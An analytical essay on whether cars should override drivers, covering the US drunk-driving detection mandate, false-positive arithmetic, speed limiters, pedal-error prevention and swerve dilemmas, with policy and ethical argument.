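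Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects a rumour that has a basis in Congress's original timetable. Congress wanted a final standard by November 2024 and gave manufacturers two to three years after that to comply. NHTSA missed that date and had not proposed a rule by late October 2026. It can extend the deadline for the standard by three years, according to its *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law*, a summary of its duties under the act. If NHTSA finished in November 2027, at the end of the extension, manufacturers would have until some time between late 2029 and late 2030 to comply.

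### Refusing to start and stopping on the road

If a car won't start for a drunk driver outside a bar, he can call a taxi. NHTSA considers blocking the car from starting likely to be effective. Intervening once the car is moving is much harder. NHTSA pointed out in an earlier report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), that another vehicle could hit a car that stops in its lane, and that an impaired driver could be left stranded in an unfamiliar area.

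An unconscious driver faces these dangers too, but there is less reason to accept them when the driver is drunk. An unconscious driver will almost certainly crash within seconds unless the car intervenes, whereas most drunk drivers get home. NHTSA cites an estimate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of 127 million drunk journeys a year. If these lead to about 12,400 deaths, there is roughly one death for every 10,000 journeys. Stopping in a fast lane could easily be more dangerous than that. If the car is already moving, it might be better for it to warn the driver, lower its top speed gradually and block a restart after the driver stops. Even a speed cap has to suit the road, because a car travelling at 30 km/h on a motorway is also a hazard.

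The choice of technology therefore affects what the car can do. An alcohol sensor can take a reading before the car moves. A system that relies on steering needs the driver to be on the road already, so it will usually detect him too late for the safest intervention. An alcohol sensor can still miss some drivers, because blood alcohol can keep rising for about an hour after the last drink. Someone who drinks quickly and leaves at once may pass the test before setting off and be over the limit ten minutes later.

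### How far the technology has got

NHTSA reported in 2024 that a review of 331 technologies had found no product on sale that could identify an alcohol-impaired driver while driving. The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a research programme NHTSA runs with carmakers, expected to have a breath sensor ready for licensing by the end of 2025. In February 2026 NHTSA said the programme's sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public.

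Passive detection is difficult partly because the driver's breath mixes with the passengers'. A sensor that confused the two would strand a sober driver taking drunk friends home, even though road safety campaigns encourage such trips. Cameras may mistake tired eyes for drunk ones, and the law's phrase "may be impaired" leaves unclear whether a tired driver counts.

American law also requires the regulator, NHTSA, to have an objective test for whatever it mandates, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's breath, and it is looking into an equivalent for touch sensors. It would have to develop further tools and procedures for cameras, which infer drunkenness from a driver's glances and facial features.

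### How many of the stopped drivers would be sober?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA told Congress that even if cars detected drunk drivers with 99.9 per cent accuracy, they could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, counting both sober drivers they stop and drunk drivers they fail to stop.

NHTSA's estimate does not follow from the numbers. An error rate of 0.1 per cent on 227 billion trips gives 227 million errors. "Tens of millions" would fit an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, which gives about 23 million, and "millions" would fit 99.999 per cent. NHTSA may have assumed that errors occur only on some trips, such as those where the driver has been drinking. If that were one trip in twenty, the total would be about 11 million. But NHTSA does not show its calculation, and taken literally, its estimate is too low, probably by a factor of ten or more.

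For a driver the car stops, the chance that it is right about him matters more than the total number of errors. Dividing the CDC's 127 million drunk trips by 227 billion total trips gives about one drunk trip in 1,800. Suppose a system correctly classifies about 99.9 per cent of drunk drivers and 99.9 per cent of sober ones, where "sober" means below the legal limit. In a million trips, about 560 drivers are drunk, and the system flags all but one of them. It also flags about 999 of the 999,440 sober drivers. So 64 per cent of the 1,558 drivers it flags are sober.

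The table applies the same calculation to the whole country, as if every car had the system.

| Accuracy | Sober trips stopped per year | Drunk trips stopped per year | Share of stopped drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,269 million | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 127 million | 2% |

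These shares are only as reliable as the figure for drunk journeys, which comes from a survey of people's own driving in 2020, a pandemic year. If the true number were ten times as high, only 15 per cent of the drivers stopped at 99.9 per cent accuracy would be sober. Some drivers would also be wrongly flagged more often than others. A good alcohol sensor should hardly ever flag someone who has drunk nothing, and most of its mistakes would involve people just below the limit. A camera is more likely to wrongly flag people who are ill, tired or unusual in some harmless way.

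A system that stops more sober drivers than drunk ones may still do more good than harm. NHTSA puts the yearly cost of deaths due to drunk driving at about $165 billion. If a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy prevented all of these deaths but wrongly stopped 227 million trips a year, each wrongful stop would have to do about $730 of harm on average to cancel the benefit. Having to take a taxi and starting work late usually does less harm than that, though being unable to drive a child to hospital can do far more. At 99 per cent accuracy, the break-even figure falls to $73, and the case for the system largely disappears. Setting the threshold for emergency braking involves the same trade-off, but here the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong and who know it. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year. NHTSA is not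 aware of any technology that claims to come close to that accuracy.

### The fight in Congress

A drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky interstate killed the Abbas family of Michigan on their way home from holiday (Burke, *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*). Representative Debbie Dingell, also of Michigan, pushed for the law after the crash. Its best-known supporter is Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigns on behalf of many victims and survivors. In April, MADD (2026) argued that nobody has the right to drive drunk and that the law affects only people who choose to.

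The first half of that argument is hard to dispute, and the critics don't try to, but the second half would be true only of a system that made no mistakes. In a statement in June, MADD (2026) also cited an IIHS estimate that the technology will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. Preventing that many deaths, about 80 per cent of the current total, would require a very effective system in nearly every car on the road, which would take many years even if sales began tomorrow.

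Carmakers mostly object that the technology isn't ready. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has warned that even occasional false readings from an immature system could get in the way of law-abiding drivers, according to Soha's *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*, a Vietnamese article citing the magazine *Car and Driver*. Even the spirits industry defends the law, though Chris Swonger, president of the Distilled Spirits Council, stresses that the technology has to be passive. A sensor set at the legal limit would also let people drive after a single drink.

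Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky objects on civil liberties grounds and asks what happens when a car classifies its driver as unfit. On 22 January 2026 he proposed an amendment to bar spending on Section 24220. The House rejected it 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026), with 57 Republicans joining 211 Democrats against it.

Efforts to block the standard continued after the vote. In April, Representative Chip Roy of Texas drafted a full repeal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026), but it never reached a vote on the House floor. Burlison (2026) drafted another repeal in May. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment by Representative Michael Cloud of Texas that denies money for writing the standard and instead provides that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then passed the funding bill 34 to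 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

That bill had not become law by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own version. By then, Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports, the Democrats had won the House in the midterm elections. House Democrats voted overwhelmingly against Massie's amendment, so repeal now looks less likely. But the sensors still have to be made to work, and a more practical bill, introduced in December 2025 and summarised by BillTrack50, offers a cash prize for passive technology that is ready to go into cars.

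### Would a perfect sensor end the dispute?

Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* objects that drivers whom the car wrongly locks out would have no appeal, no human review and no fixed time after which it must let them try again. These are good objections to the law as it stands. A sensor that never made a mistake would answer most of them, and would also satisfy the carmakers. Emergency braking is over in seconds and most drivers can override it, but a lockout that a drunk driver could cancel would be useless, because alcohol has impaired his judgement. The lockout therefore has to be impossible, or nearly impossible, to override, which leaves a sober driver no quick way to correct the car's mistake. A second test by another method, such as a breath tube in the glove compartment, would help the sober driver without helping the drunk one.

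Cloud's objection would apply even if the sensor were perfect. He told Moran (2026), in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, that the law creates a surveillance system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect". Part of his worry is about data, and MADD's reply does not fully address it. The group says that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or sell information about drivers, and in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) it rejects any technology that gives the government or the police access. But that does not necessarily mean the law forbids data collection. The lawyers in Mondaq note that the statute does not specify who may receive the data or how long they may keep it, while many new cars already send information to manufacturers and insurers. Congress could settle this by requiring the car to delete each reading immediately.

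Cloud also objects that innocent people should not have to pass a test before every journey. Engineering cannot settle whether that is a serious wrong or a small burden justified by saving thousands of lives, because the dispute is about what is permissible. Even a flawless sensor could stop someone who ought to drive. For example, driving may be the best option for a woman who is over the limit after three glasses of wine and is fleeing a violent partner or a wildfire.

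### Interlocks for convicted drivers

Courts have long ordered convicted drunk drivers to use alcohol interlocks, and NHTSA describes these breath-test devices as proven to work for this group. Auto Express' *Stop drink-drive repeat offenders with alcohol lock devices on their cars* cites two studies of reoffending:

| Study | Without an interlock | With an interlock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
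| United States, 2006 | 6.7% | 2.4% | 64% |
| France, 2025 | 6% (after a licence suspension) | 1.6–2.1% | 65–73% |

The similar results are encouraging, but drivers who get an interlock may differ from those who lose their licence. They may be more willing to change, or richer, since a device costs about £1,000 to buy and fit in Britain. It is also easier to reduce reoffending while the interlock is in the car than after it is removed. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, says international evidence supports a lasting effect when a scheme is run well.

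MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) gives a much more striking number, but it is the campaign group's own count of blocked attempts. A driver who fails the test three times in one evening may be counted three times, and may still borrow another car.

Interlocks for convicted drivers are less controversial than Section 24220, partly because these drivers are more likely to be drunk. Suppose they try to drive drunk on one trip in fifty. With the same 99.9 per cent accuracy as before, only about 5 per cent of the drivers whom the device stops would be sober, compared with 64 per cent in the general population. The driver also knows that he is taking a test, and a court has already convicted him. Blaze Media, which attacks the universal requirement, calls interlocks a proven approach for this reason. In a 2025 RAC survey of 2,395 drivers,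 82 per cent supported interlocks for repeat offenders, and the British government has said it will consult on introducing them. A similar argument applies to speed limiters for convicted speeders.

Waiting for a conviction does nothing to stop a drunk driver who kills someone before the police have ever caught him. The best argument for Section 24220 is that a passive system in every car could stop him.

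### Europe watches the driver but lets him drive

European law currently requires more monitoring than American law, but a much milder response. Hughes (2026) reports in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* that driver monitoring became compulsory on all new cars in Europe on 7 July 2026. The latest requirement is a system that warns distracted drivers. It must react once the driver has looked away from the road for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

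At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. NHTSA worries that alerts like these could teach drivers that it is fine to look away for any shorter time. But if the limit were much lower, the warnings would annoy drivers who were reading a road sign or checking a mirror, and those drivers would switch them off.

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires drowsiness and distraction systems to process their data inside the car, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. The American statute leaves open what happens to the data. The EU rules address most of the worry about insurers and the police, though not the objection to having a camera pointed at one's face.

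European cars must also be easy to fit with an alcohol interlock, although they don't have to come with one. Without one, a drunk driver whose eyes wander will hear a warning but can ignore it and keep driving.

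## May a car refuse a command to accelerate or to speed?

A driver parked outside a bakery means to press the brake but presses the accelerator, and the car jumps towards the window. Another driver, late for work, presses the accelerator because he wants to drive at 70 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The car could refuse both commands by limiting engine power. This would serve the first driver's purpose, because he never wanted to move, but it would stop the second from doing what he has decided to do.

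### Pressing the wrong pedal

A pedal error gets worse quickly because the driver believes his foot is on the brake and presses harder when the car moves. If the car starts 2 metres from a window and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it hits the glass after 1.2 seconds at about 12 km/h, before he has had time to work out what is wrong.

Automatic emergency braking may not save a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, because under the UN rules flooring the accelerator can cancel the braking. Pedal error therefore needs a separate system.

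The car has to infer a pedal mistake from how the driver presses the accelerator and from what is around the car. A driver pulling away normally eases the pedal down, while one who thinks he is braking in a hurry stamps on it. A driver joining a fast road from a standstill may also stamp on it, so stamping alone is weak evidence of a mistake. It is stronger evidence when there is a wall 2 metres ahead, because hardly anyone would want full power there.

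Suppose that 100 of every million hard presses of the accelerator from a standstill are mistakes, and that 50 of those happen close to an obstacle. If only 10 of the deliberate presses happen there, then 50 of the 60 hard presses towards an obstacle, or 83 per cent, are mistakes. A system that refused every hard press from a standstill would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why the car needs to detect obstacles in front of it. A wrong refusal from a standstill also does little harm, because the car just stays where it is.

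Japan asked for common international rules in September 2022, citing its drivers aged 75 and over (GlobalAutoRegs). Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The resulting standard, UN Regulation No. 175, has been in force since 23 June 2025 (United Nations treaty record, 2024). It covers systems that detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden unwanted acceleration.

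*Test method to evaluate the performance of acceleration control pedal error*, from the British standards body BSI, describes how to test such a system. A light vehicle accelerates in a straight line, forwards or in reverse, and the testers check whether it avoids or softens a collision. The tests start from a standstill, so they don't cover a driver who presses the wrong pedal while rolling towards a queue at 40 km/h.

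Researchers still have basic work to do on how many crashes these systems prevent. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists documents from March 2026 that include a set of research questions and a plan for a driving simulator experiment. The Japanese figure shows which drivers make the mistake but doesn't measure how often a car would catch it. Successes are also hard to count because a prevented crash leaves no police record.

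Wrong refusals should be rare, but some could be deadly. A driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing should drive through the barrier, but the car could mistake this for a pedal error. He needs a way to override the refusal. Pressing harder can't serve as the override, because a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake does that too. Lifting the foot and pressing again would be a better signal, since a driver who thinks he is braking is unlikely to release the pedal. Nobody has much reason to object to a system that blocks pedal errors and reliably lets drivers override wrong refusals, so preventing pedal errors seems to have near-consensus support.

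### Four ways to resist a speeding driver

Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit from road signs with a camera, looks it up on a digital map, or does both. What the car does with this information varies a great deal:

| Form | What the car does | How the driver can keep speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flashes, sounds or vibrates | Ignore it |
| Pedal resistance | Makes the accelerator harder to press | Press harder |
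| Soft cap | Holds back power at the limit | Push through it or press a button |
| Hard cap | Holds back power at the limit | Tamper with the system |

The EU does not accept a hard cap on speed, and its detailed rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), keeps the warnings mild. A driver doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears a sound after three seconds, and one barely over the limit hears it after six. To limit annoyance, the sound must stop within five seconds. It normally returns only after the driver drops below the limit and exceeds it again, or enters a zone with a lower limit, so a driver who holds 65 km/h for ten minutes may hear only five seconds of sound.

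A soft cap must start to act within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the speed limit. It reduces power, and in cars and vans it may also brake, slowing the vehicle by no more than 3 metres per second squared. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, without flooring it, unless he has chosen a stricter setting. The cap then stays off until he drops back to the limit, takes his foot off the pedal for more than six seconds or reaches a lower limit. One push can therefore keep the cap off for a whole stretch of motorway. He can also switch the system off completely, but it comes back on the next time he starts the car.

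Drivers have so many ways to override the system or switch it off that the European Commission can fairly describe the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed". The rule also requires manufacturers to report how far people drive with the system on and off, and how much of the time they override it. National authorities had to pass these figures to the Commission from July 2024, at least every six months for two years. These figures should be much better evidence than the carmakers' forecast of how many drivers would switch the system off.

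### What happened when cars refused to speed

New York City has tried a much firmer version on its own employees. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 municipal vehicles and school buses that had a limiter with 270 similar ones that did not, during the 60 days before and the 60 days after the city switched each limiter on.

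The limiter stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph (18 km/h) over the speed limit recorded on a digital map. It did not apply the brakes, so a vehicle could still pick up speed downhill. Drivers could not switch it off, but they could press a dashboard button to override it for 15 seconds.

Traffic in New York is often too slow for anyone to speed, so the researchers counted only time when a vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the limit. In vehicles with limiters, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 per cent, from 3.17 to 1.14 per cent. In the comparison vehicles it rose slightly, from 3.13 to 3.43 per cent, so the season and the weather do not explain the drop. Milder speeding did not change, which suggests that the limiter, rather than more careful driving, caused the drop.

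The reduction was 82 per cent on roads with a 50 mph limit but only 50 per cent on 25 mph streets. Yahoodik and colleagues suspect that the fixed 11 mph margin is partly responsible. It is 22 per cent of a 50 mph limit but 44 per cent of a 25 mph limit, so the limiter allowed proportionally the most speeding on the streets with the most pedestrians. They suggest trying a margin of 10 or 20 per cent instead.

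The city also fitted limiters to vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. In 130 of these vehicles, the share of time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49 per cent, although milder speeding rose a little. This result is less secure because it covers only the 30 days before and the 30 days after the limiters were fitted, with no comparison group. Of the 61 vehicles that sped most in the first month, 59 improved in the second, but some would have improved anyway, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

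The study measured speeding, not crashes. Its drivers were city employees using work vehicles that they knew their employer tracked. They still used the button to disable the cap hundreds of times in the first four months, when only 50 cars had limiters, according to Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). If the total was 600, that is about once per car every ten days. This count doesn't separate drivers who were merging onto a fast road from drivers who were impatient.

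European trials support the same conclusion. Yahoodik and colleagues report that limiters cut the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones from 15 to 1 per cent on one London bus route and from 18 to 3 per cent on another. They also cite a Dutch study which found that speed assistance could reduce road deaths by 21 per cent and hospital admissions by 15 per cent. PROSPER, an EU-funded project, projected 19 to 28 per cent fewer deaths across six countries if the market decided who got the technology, and 26 to 50 per cent fewer if governments required it. These reductions in deaths are projected rather than observed, but there is little doubt that limiters reduce speeding. When the editorial *Is intelligent speed adaptation ready for deployment?* appeared in 2012, researchers had been working on limiters for 30 years, and large-scale use was still not assured.

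### Should every car have a hard cap?

The moral argument for a hard cap on speed starts from the harm that speeding does to people outside the car. Governments already forbid speeding, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. On this argument, the law should require a change to cars if it would prevent much of that harm without taking away anything important that drivers are legally entitled to do or causing comparable harm in some other way. A further condition is that cameras, fines and education cannot achieve as much. Cities put bollards at the end of pedestrian streets for the same reason, and few drivers object.

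If this argument is right, the objection that the cap is paternalistic mostly fails, because the cap mainly protects pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers rather than the driver it restricts. Someone speeding on an empty road at night has a better complaint, since he may be endangering only himself. But his objection is really to the speed limit, and it would apply equally to a police officer enforcing that limit. If a limit is too low for an empty road, the remedy is to raise it.

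A subtler objection is that a driver who cannot speed no longer chooses to obey the speed limit, and so loses a little of his moral responsibility. But he still chooses whether to tailgate, read his phone or run a red light, and it seems wrong to let other people die to preserve his choice to speed. The objection is stronger when the rule does not fit the situation, because a police officer can hear a speeding driver's reason and let him go, while a driver whose car refuses to accelerate has no one to appeal to.

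The car may also have the wrong speed limit. A system can pass the EU test if it has the right limit for 90 per cent of the distance, so someone who drives 15,000 km a year could cover 1,500 km with the wrong one. The test also leaves out heavy rain, fog and signs hidden by leaves. In New York, where fast roads run above or beside slow ones, the limiters sometimes picked the wrong road. If the system mistakes a 50 mph road for a 25 mph service road, the car cannot accelerate above 36 mph, while the traffic behind it is doing 50. The city corrected the map by hand where this kept happening. A driver can override a soft cap at once, but a driver with a hard cap has to wait for somebody to fix the map.

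Overtaking is harder to dismiss. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 90, and a driver must gain 60 metres on it to pass safely. Oncoming cars are travelling at the limit.

| Speed while overtaking | Time needed | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 21.6 s | 1,080 m |
| 110 km/h | 7.2 s | 400 m |

With a hard cap, the driver should hardly ever overtake that lorry. Staying behind it at 80 km/h instead of driving at 90 would add only 50 seconds over 10 km. But he may start to overtake anyway, out of habit or because he misjudges the gap, and get stuck halfway. Drivers would probably learn to overtake less, but some would learn too late. A 15-second override would cover the whole manoeuvre at 110 km/h.

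A hard cap could trap a few drivers in this way and still save many more people than it killed. That may be enough to justify it, as it is for other safety equipment that occasionally kills someone. But a soft cap would avoid most of these deaths while slowing drivers who speed out of inattention or habit. It would not stop drivers who are determined to speed, and they may well be the most dangerous.

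### The drive to hospital

A father might drive as fast as he can because his daughter is in the car and struggling to breathe. GenEth's ethicists would leave such a driver in control, but they assumed that there was a patient in the car.

A driver who speeds in an emergency often saves less time than he thinks. Crossing 5 km of a town at 70 km/h instead of 50 saves at most 1.7 minutes, some of which will be lost at red lights. Over 60 km of country road, driving at 130 km/h instead of 100 saves just over 8 minutes. The reason to speed is therefore strongest in the countryside, where the driver saves more time and puts fewer people at risk, and where an ambulance may have a long way to come.

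The car would struggle to verify a driver's claim that his passenger is seriously ill. A hospital set as the destination proves little. A seat sensor can detect a passenger but not her illness, and a friend can fake illness in front of a cabin camera. Suppose one trip in 100,000 is a real emergency, and drivers would enter a hospital on one in 1,000 of the other trips just to remove the speed cap. There would then be about 100 false claims for each real emergency.

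An emergency operator could judge the situation better than the car. The father could call the emergency number and set off at the speed limit while he talks, and the operator could lift the cap remotely for half an hour. The operator might also give him better advice, such as to stop and wait for a nearby ambulance. A liar could fool the operator too, but he would have to lie on a recorded line. But this scheme needs a phone signal, which the father is most likely to lack on a long country road, where speed would help most.

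The alternative is to let the driver lift the cap without proving anything and to check afterwards, so the car does not have to judge his reasons. The car records when and where he lifted it, for how long, and how fast he drove. If anyone asks, the father can point to the hospital's admission record, while the man who was late for work has no such record and pays a fine. The car could also raise the cap by, say, 20 km/h instead of removing it, so that a panicking parent does not drive through a town at 120 km/h.

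American laws on speed limiters already include overrides, but these aren't designed for an emergency drive to hospital. Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?* reports that limiters in Arizona must let a driver go up to 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds. Where the limit is 60 mph, this saves at most ten seconds, which helps with overtaking or merging but hardly at all with reaching a hospital. Washington State will let drivers override the limiter three times a month, so a driver who has used all three for overtaking will have none left for a medical emergency. Logging overrides would be better than limiting their number, because drivers could still use one in an emergency.

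Europe would probably have to change its law before it could log every override, because the EU rule bars speed assistance systems from keeping or transmitting data about particular speeding incidents beyond what the system needs to work or other vehicle approval rules require. Some drivers who would accept a cap would also object to the record. If Americans overrode the cap on one in 1,000 of their 227 billion yearly trips, there would be 227 million overrides a year, so the authorities could check only a sample or the drivers who did it often.

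A logged override would therefore handle the hospital drive well enough, and better than any attempt to verify the emergency in advance, but it would not stop a driver who doesn't care about fines.

### Limiters for convicted speeders

American legislators have mostly left ordinary drivers alone and gone after the worst speeders. Washington, D.C., acted first, and BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* dates the start of its programme to October 2025. The states followed quickly, although most of their laws have not taken effect yet:

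| Place | Who may have to fit a device | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving | In force since October 2025 |
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of reckless driving, severe speeding or street racing | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Maryland | Repeat speeders and some other serious offenders | In force since 1 October 2026, but still starting up |
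| New York City | Drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year | Pilot begins in 2027 |
| Arizona | Some serious speeders who would otherwise lose their licence | From 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii | Excessive speeders (warnings only) and racers (a limiter) | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Drivers who lose their licence after two serious offences in 12 months | From 1 January 2028 |
| Georgia | Drivers convicted of extreme speeding or reckless driving | Fully in force from 1 July 2028 |
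| Washington State | Drivers convicted of excessive speeding or reckless driving | From January 2029 |

Maryland has until October 2027 to fully launch its pilot, according to 92Q's *Habitual Speeders In Maryland Could Face GPS Based Vehicle Restrictions*, and lawmakers will review the results in 2031. Michigan legislators were still drafting a bill in November, according to Daily Press' *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026).

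The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires an offender to fit a limiter to every car he owns, normally at his own expense, and bars him from driving a car without one. It also makes tampering a crime. The device must keep an electronic log and be able to send it within 24 hours to the state commission that runs the programme, so Virginia already has most of what a logged override would need. But on 27 July, almost four weeks after the programme began, the Commission on the Virginia Alcohol Safety Action Program's *Notice of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026) announced that the commission was only considering a regulation to govern it.

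These laws have broad support. Virginia's House of Delegates approved the final version, with the governor's changes, by 86 votes to 9, according to Plural's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program established; penalty* (2025). Politicians of both parties have sponsored or signed such laws in other states. By contrast, California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required only a warning system, but in every new car. The bill never became law.

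The difference arises mainly because a limiter takes away something most people have now, but lets an offender facing suspension keep driving. In Land Line's *States turn to tech to slow down speed addicts* (2026), Representative Quang Nguyen, who sponsored Arizona's law, called it a "get back to work bill" and said it was about "Big Brother already removing the privilege to drive". The public may also benefit, because a suspended driver can still get into his car and speed, while a limiter makes speeding difficult.

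As with alcohol interlocks, a court has looked at the driver's own conduct, so he can't complain that the law treats him as a suspect without evidence. New York's pilot is weaker on this point because speed cameras photograph number plates, and the owner's son may have incurred the 16 tickets. Virginia's rule can similarly burden families, since a wife who has never had a ticket may find a limiter on the car she shares with her husband. State law requires the commission to keep the inconvenience to other users small, but she will still be unable to speed up to finish overtaking a lorry.

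Todd Spencer, president of the truckers' association that publishes Land Line, doubts that devices are the answer and prefers better driver training. Training may help people who speed because they misjudge the danger. It seems less promising for someone with 16 tickets in a year, who has already been warned repeatedly.

Land Line asks how far the government's power to limit a car's speed will go. The reasons for limiting convicted speeders do not apply to other drivers, because those reasons depend on what a driver has already done and on the licence he would otherwise lose. A legislator can therefore vote for Virginia's law and oppose a hard cap on every car without contradiction.

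## Should a car stop a manoeuvre that endangers the driver's friends?

A driver can endanger passengers who trusted him enough to get in and who cannot reach the brake. Suppose he is driving three close friends. He might overtake a lorry on a blind crest to impress them while they tell him to stop. He might swerve towards trees to spare a fox, or steer towards a crash barrier to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped out. In each case, the car could overrule him and keep him in his lane.

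These cases are hypothetical. Nearly all of the closest published cases involve driverless cars, which have no driver to overrule, so some of the arguments about them do not apply when a human is driving.

The case for stopping the driver is strong for the overtake, arguable for the fox and most disputed for the pedestrian, even if his friends are in equal danger each time. The three situations differ in who else bears the risk, who has agreed to it, and whether stopping him would hurt anyone.

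| Manoeuvre | Who bears the risk | Who has agreed to it | Who suffers if the car stops him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind overtake | The driver, his friends and anyone coming the other way | Only the driver | Nobody |
| Swerve for a fox | The driver and his friends | At most the driver | The fox |
| Swerve for a pedestrian | The driver and his friends | At most the driver | The pedestrian |

### The blind overtake

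Suppose a driver needs 400 metres of clear road to overtake a lorry, as in the earlier example with a 90 km/h limit, but can see only 150 metres before the crest. On a quiet road with one oncoming car a minute, oncoming cars are on average 1.5 km apart, so there is about a one in six chance that one is in the 250 metres he cannot see. If his car keeps him behind the lorry, he gets home a minute later.

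This driver may understand the danger and enjoy it, so intervention has to be justified by the harm to other people rather than as the correction of a mistake. His friends have told him to stop, so there is no reason to think they accepted the risk. Even if they had cheered him on, the family in the oncoming car would not have agreed to it. The case for intervening would be much weaker on a closed airfield with friends who all wanted the ride, although a sixteen-year-old in the back might object but keep quiet for fear of looking timid.

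The car can therefore intervene without information about the friends' views. It has to detect that the crest hides the road and act before the driver is alongside the lorry, because steering him back after that would push him into the lorry.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the ethics of driverless cars should pay more attention to ordinary traffic, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, and less to rare dilemmas. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez discuss his argument at length in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* The argument applies equally to cars with drivers. Reckless overtaking is surely far more common than a choice between a friend and a pedestrian, and a system that prevented it would save more lives than one designed for that choice.

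### The fox

Hitting the fox probably won't hurt anyone in the car, but hitting a tree at 80 km/h could kill everyone inside.

Most people would let a fox die rather than endanger the driver's friends. In 2017 a German government commission drew up guidelines for self-driving cars that put human life above damage to animals or property, according to the World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017). Participants in the Moral Machine, an online survey about crashes of driverless cars, also strongly preferred sparing humans to sparing pets. Both sources concern cars without drivers, but a friend's life does not matter less because a human is driving. A driver who sincerely thinks a fox is worth dying for may risk his own life, but his friends have not agreed to risk theirs.

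The case is arguable only because the car may be wrong about what ran out. Suppose the swerve gives each of the four people in the car a 1 per cent chance of dying, or 0.04 expected deaths in total, and a child hit after hard braking would have a 50 per cent chance of dying. If only the number of deaths matters, the car should stop the swerve when the chance that the "fox" is really a child is below 0.04/0.5, or 8 per cent. It should therefore do so if it is 95 per cent sure it sees a fox, but allow the swerve if it is only 90 per cent sure. The driver may also have seen something the sensors missed, such as a child running after a dog.

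The animal's size also matters, because a large deer can come through the windscreen and a driver who swerves to avoid one may be protecting his friends. If the car is already sliding towards the verge, a sharp correction could make it spin.

### The pedestrian

The driver is doing 70 km/h when a pedestrian steps out, and by the time he reacts she is 15 metres away. If he only brakes, at 8 m/s², he hits her at about 42 km/h. To miss her, he has to move about 1.2 metres sideways. A hard swerve at 5 m/s² does this in 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 13.5 metres. He can therefore narrowly avoid her, but he then hits the barrier at nearly full speed, at an angle of about 10 degrees.

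Whether the swerve reduces the expected number of deaths depends on the barrier. Suppose the pedestrian would have a 20 per cent chance of dying if the car only braked, or 0.2 expected deaths. If the barrier is smooth and strong, swerving might give each of the three friends a 2 per cent chance of dying, or 0.06 expected deaths in total. If the barrier is weak and has a ravine behind it, each friend's chance might be 20 per cent, or 0.6 expected deaths in total. These invented figures leave out the driver's own risk, which he may be willing to take.

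There seems to be little reason for the car to stop the driver if there is a strong barrier. If there is a ravine instead, a car designed only to minimise deaths would steer back and hit the pedestrian, which many people would find appalling.

### One number for harm

GenEth, Anderson and Anderson's program, has a single feature for harm to persons, which cannot represent what makes the pedestrian case difficult.

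If the car takes control, it probably injures or kills the pedestrian. If it leaves the driver in control, it may let his friends die. Suppose an ethicist considers these outcomes equally bad and gives both actions a harm score of −2. Both actions also end in a collision, so the differences in favour of taking control are (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), a gain in lane-keeping and an equal loss of autonomy. These are the same differences as for the driver who keeps straying from his lane with nothing ahead, and in that case the ethicists wanted the car to take control. The program's rule therefore has the car steer back into its lane and hit the pedestrian.

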